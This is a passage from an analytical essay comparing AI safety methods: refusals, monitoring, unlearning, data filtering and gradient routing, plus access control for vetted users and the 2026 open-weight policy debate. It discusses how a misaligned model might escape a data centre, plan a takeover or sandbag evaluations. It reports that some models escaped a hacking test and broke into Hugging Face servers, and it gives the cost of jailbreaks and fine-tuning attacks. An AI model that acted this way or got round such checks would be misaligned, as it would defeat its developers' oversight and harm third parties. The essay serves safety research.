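This supports the first premise, but it ignores what failed attempts cost the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a 1% risk that the developer notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

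p / [p + 0.01 × (1 − p)]

or about 1 in 2,000, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Real attackers open new accounts and learn from their failures, so their odds are better than this. Still, a system that detects attackers can afford to miss an occasional attempt, provided it catches most of the people involved first.

The other half of the premise is true by definition if the knowledge is gone. It is often false for unlearned models, as Rybak and colleagues' search over prompts suggested. It is closer to true for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, although a user can still paste the missing material into the prompt.

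Removal has a clearer advantage against an attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking questions. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A safety system that reads only the text cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who wants a virus to escape immunity, so it has to refuse both or answer both. Removing the knowledge from the model keeps the answer from the attacker, but also from the researcher.

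Removal would bring only a modest gain for a well-defended hosted model. FAR.AI estimated that an automated attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models it tested, so removal would matter mainly when someone did find one. Roland and colleagues point out that developers have to retune refusals and classifiers for every release, so removal might also save some work. The gain would be larger for the model that cost $58 to break, but a company that has not invested in good classifiers is unlikely to accept a more demanding change to pretraining. Removal does nothing about harms that require no rare knowledge, such as fraud.

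### The weight holder

Someone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals and run it where nobody monitors it, so almost any protection that removal adds in this setting is a gain. O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning attacks provide good evidence that data filtering makes harmful knowledge hard to restore. The evidence for gradient routing comes from smaller models and weaker attacks. Most unlearning methods do not make the knowledge hard to restore.

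Protection in this case means more work for the attacker, who has to find enough text to teach the model the subject again. The attacker can also download a different model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises an MIT Technology Review article that puts open models only a few months behind the best closed ones. If one of those open models still has the knowledge, removing it from the others hardly slows attackers down. Removal by a single developer therefore helps most when its model is well ahead of every unprotected one.

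Theft of a closed model is a particular problem for removable modules. A company that serves several versions from one set of weights, as GRAM allows, has to store every module somewhere, and a thief who copies everything gets the virology module too. The company could keep the sensitive modules on a few well-guarded machines and run only the version without them elsewhere, so that a thief would be more likely to get that version.

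The same arrangement would limit misuse by employees, which Roger lists as one risk of models that a company uses internally. Roland and colleagues connect the arrangement to the security principle of least privilege, under which people get only the permissions their task requires.

### The misaligned model

Roger's main concern in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* is a model that would act against its developers if it could, and he argues that missing information would obstruct it. Such a model could hardly threaten people with a biological weapon if it knew no biology. It would have trouble hacking its way out of a data centre if 90% of the software vulnerabilities it knew were fake and it could not tell which, because its first attempt would probably fail and expose it. It might not know which of its thoughts humans can read, and it would find a takeover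 hard to plan if it had never read about one and did not know what people outside the laboratory were doing or what countermeasures they had prepared.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives a longer list of 16 kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to confine. They include how the developer trains, tests and oversees the model, who works at the laboratory, what hardware the model runs on, and the fact that the model is an AI. Using filtering to produce a separate model for every combination would take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 training runs.

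Much of this knowledge is also useful. Models that work on security or alignment need it most, and they are among the models a developer would most want to control. A model that writes code inside a laboratory will also see much of the laboratory's software while working, even if its training data left that software out.

According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped a test of their hacking ability and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the following month. A developer cannot remove the ability it is trying to measure, so only containment and monitoring could have prevented the break-in.

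Roger also claims that removal is relatively easy to evaluate. He contrasts it with coup probes, which read a model's activations for signs that it is considering a takeover. Such a probe is hard to test without a model that really is planning one.

A model might hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on an ordinary test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The retraining test should avoid this problem, because retraining the model on some of the questions should make it perform as well as it can on them, and Roger expects this to carry over to the rest. Monitoring the chain of thought, by comparison, depends on what the model writes down.

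The second premise is therefore well supported in one respect, since fine-tuning has repeatedly exposed methods that only hid knowledge. A test that recovers nothing is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. The rest of Roger's case is still a conjecture, because he presents no experiment on whether a misaligned model would do less harm without the information.

Roger suggests that developers could teach a model false facts, such as fake vulnerabilities, so that it cannot tell which of its beliefs to trust, but the simplest version failed in his tests. Honest users might receive the false facts, and attackers could catalogue them. He adds that deceiving AI systems could make it harder for a company to make credible promises to them, such as a promise of payment.

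### Access for vetted users

Both refusal and removal can keep knowledge from people with good reasons to want it. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first turned to a leading commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the company's requests. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, The Indian Express reports. A commercial model with its hacking knowledge removed would have been no more helpful.

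Wybitul proposes *access control*, in which the developer checks who the user is as well as what the user asks. Experts would group sensitive subjects by risk and choose a form of verification for each group. In his example, basic pathogen biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system refuses restricted requests by default and tells the user which credential would unlock them. If the classification is uncertain, the system can give the answer and keep a fuller record for review.

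A single identity check could cost less than $2 per user. Using Anthropic's data on how people use its models, Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused. The comparison is now less favourable to verification, because the latest version refuses only about 0.05% of real traffic.

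Wybitul considers three ways to enforce the categories. Separate models with different knowledge would be robust, but a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of them. Classifiers are quick to deploy, but they are sometimes weaker than the model they guard, and attackers can exploit the difference. The third way, which he calls entirely theoretical, combines UNDO with gradient routing. The developer would unlearn the sensitive categories, distil the result into a new model with a small module for each category, and route the gradients from each category to its module. The finished model would switch on a module when needed, and a separate program would detect this and check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to its knowledge.

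GRAM has since shown that part of this can work in small models, although the developer, not the model, decides which modules are on. When Roland and colleagues compared five capability profiles, GRAM used a fifth of the training computation that separate filtered models did and added at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers.

Removable modules would restrict legitimate users less than a blanket filter, because a module can stay on for certified users such as virologists, while a filter removes the knowledge for everyone. Roland and colleagues present this as an improvement on today's tiers, in which a user gets either every ability or a weaker model overall. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already divide access more finely than that, but both contain the knowledge, so a jailbreak of the public version can still reach it.

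Access control has problems that removal cannot fix. It links real identities to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in some countries cannot get the certificates available elsewhere, and Wybitul suggests approving them manually in the meantime. Students practising on capture-the-flag challenges usually have no certificate. Checking credentials partly answers Roger's objection that a company can almost never tell a student's account from a criminal's, but certified people can also misuse what they learn.

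Vetting also requires someone to control access to the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, notes that some open-weight models are highly competitive with closed ones. It suggests that future schemes may need help from inference providers, the companies that run models for other people. Such schemes would still miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

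### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models became a political issue in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes this to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that open weights let many outside researchers find flaws and build safeguards, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

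Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagrees with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

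Amodei then mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies", meaning GRAM, as one method that may make open-weight models safer. If removal worked well enough, a company could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest, and much of the disagreement would disappear. Amodei does not claim that removal works that well, and he writes that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

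Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, went much further in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. He wants the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. He also fairly criticizes the industry letter for not explaining which weights are safe to publish. But in its summary of his argument, AE Studio calls refusals "safety theater" and says a GRAM model behaves as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even after attackers tried to train it back in.

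The published results on removal cover text prediction, not practical tasks, and only attackers with limited data. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, or 560 times as many. Refusals also help protect hosted models, since on the strongest ones they are part of a defence that is hard to break.

Some replies to Anthropic concerned its motives. The Next Web quotes one critic who attributed the company's reluctance to competition between open weights and its "corporate economic strategy". Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, as many signatories do in open ones, but neither interest is evidence of who is right about the risk. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a research institute, argues that the United States should stop restricting its own laboratories and out-build China. Lambert (2026) had already warned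 in April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a backlash against open models could weaken cybersecurity.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that keeping weights private did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which involved closed models under their developer's control. However, private weights are meant to limit misuse by outsiders, and they let OpenAI stop running the models, which it could not have done had the weights been published.

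*Wrong Answer* (2026), a reply to Rosenblatt on the blog A Plebe's Site, asks who would decide what counts as dangerous and suggests that the category could grow to include political opinions. Refusal training raises the same question, but a decision to remove knowledge from published weights is harder to contest because users cannot switch the knowledge back on. Access control would at least let people apply for it.

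The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite side in *AI #179 Part 2*, which has a section headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". O'Brien and colleagues' results are some evidence against this for specialist biology, but there is much less evidence against it for hacking or for models as capable as the current leaders.

According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in late September that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Removing harmful knowledge from Anthropic's own models would not change that risk.

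### What refusals and monitoring do better

Monitors expose attackers, and the developer can also correct a monitor after release. With filtering or routing, the developer chooses before pretraining which subjects to remove, and removing another later requires unlearning or another pretraining run.

The costs are hard to compare because GRAM's falls during training, while that of classifiers continues for as long as people use the model. GRAM's compute ratio on general text was 0.96, which amounts to losing 4% of the training compute, or about $20 million if the training run cost $500 million. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run a model. Roland and colleagues add that companies may prefer to avoid the complexity that GRAM would bring to production.

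Stella Biderman, who worked on the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. Companies have the resources, she said, but avoid revealing details of their pretraining.

Unproven removal could also do harm by making a company overconfident. A company that wrongly believed it had deleted a model's knowledge of virology might weaken its classifiers or publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. It could later restore the classifiers, but it could not take back the weights. Publishing weights therefore requires much stronger evidence of removal than adding removal to a hosted model that already has other safeguards.

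### Using the methods together

Many removal researchers treat it as an addition to monitoring. Roger wants monitoring or probes for anything that a model could rediscover or read in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave broader protection when combined with circuit breaking. Suppose that monitoring stops 99 of every 100 attackers, and that removal stops nine in ten of those who get through. Then one attacker in 1,000 succeeds, as long as the two defences fail independently. They may not, because an attacker skilled enough to beat the monitors is more likely than most to know what information to put in the prompt. An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid monitoring altogether, so removal would be the only one of the two defences left, and it would stop nine in ten.

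Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applies a similar approach to publishing models. The company has released two open-weight models. It tests each one for safety and studies whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It also releases models in stages and supports defenders, so that others have time to prepare. At each stage, it aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

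The table compares the methods as they stand in October 2026.

| | Refusal training | Monitoring | Unlearning | Data filtering | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only user | Varies widely between developers | Strong on the best systems; also identifies attackers | Stops ordinary questions, but special prompts recover some knowledge | Little to elicit, unless the user supplies it | Similar to filtering in small models |
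| Weight holder | A few fine-tuning steps undo it | No protection | Light fine-tuning undoes most methods | Best evidence of lasting protection | Close to filtering, against limited attacks |
| Misaligned model | Little protection | Useful while reasoning stays readable | Knowledge may remain in the weights | Withholds facts better than skills | As for filtering, and can vary by deployment |
| Cost | Low; some harmless requests refused | About 1% more computation in use for Anthropic's latest system | Low, except for distillation | Cheap to filter, but one training run per profile | One run, with a small loss of general ability and more engineering |
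| Reversibility | Developer can retrain | Developer can change it at any time | Developer can return to the original weights | Restoring a subject takes more training | Modules switch on and off; new subjects need new training |
| Testability | Testers must find the prompts that break it | Same, and evasion is hard to rule out | Retraining test exposes most failures | Fine-tuning attacks measure the cost of recovery | Same, but only small models tested |
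| Maturity | Standard practice | Standard practice for leading hosted models | Research; recovery remains a problem | In use at some companies, with few details public | Research; not in Anthropic's production models |
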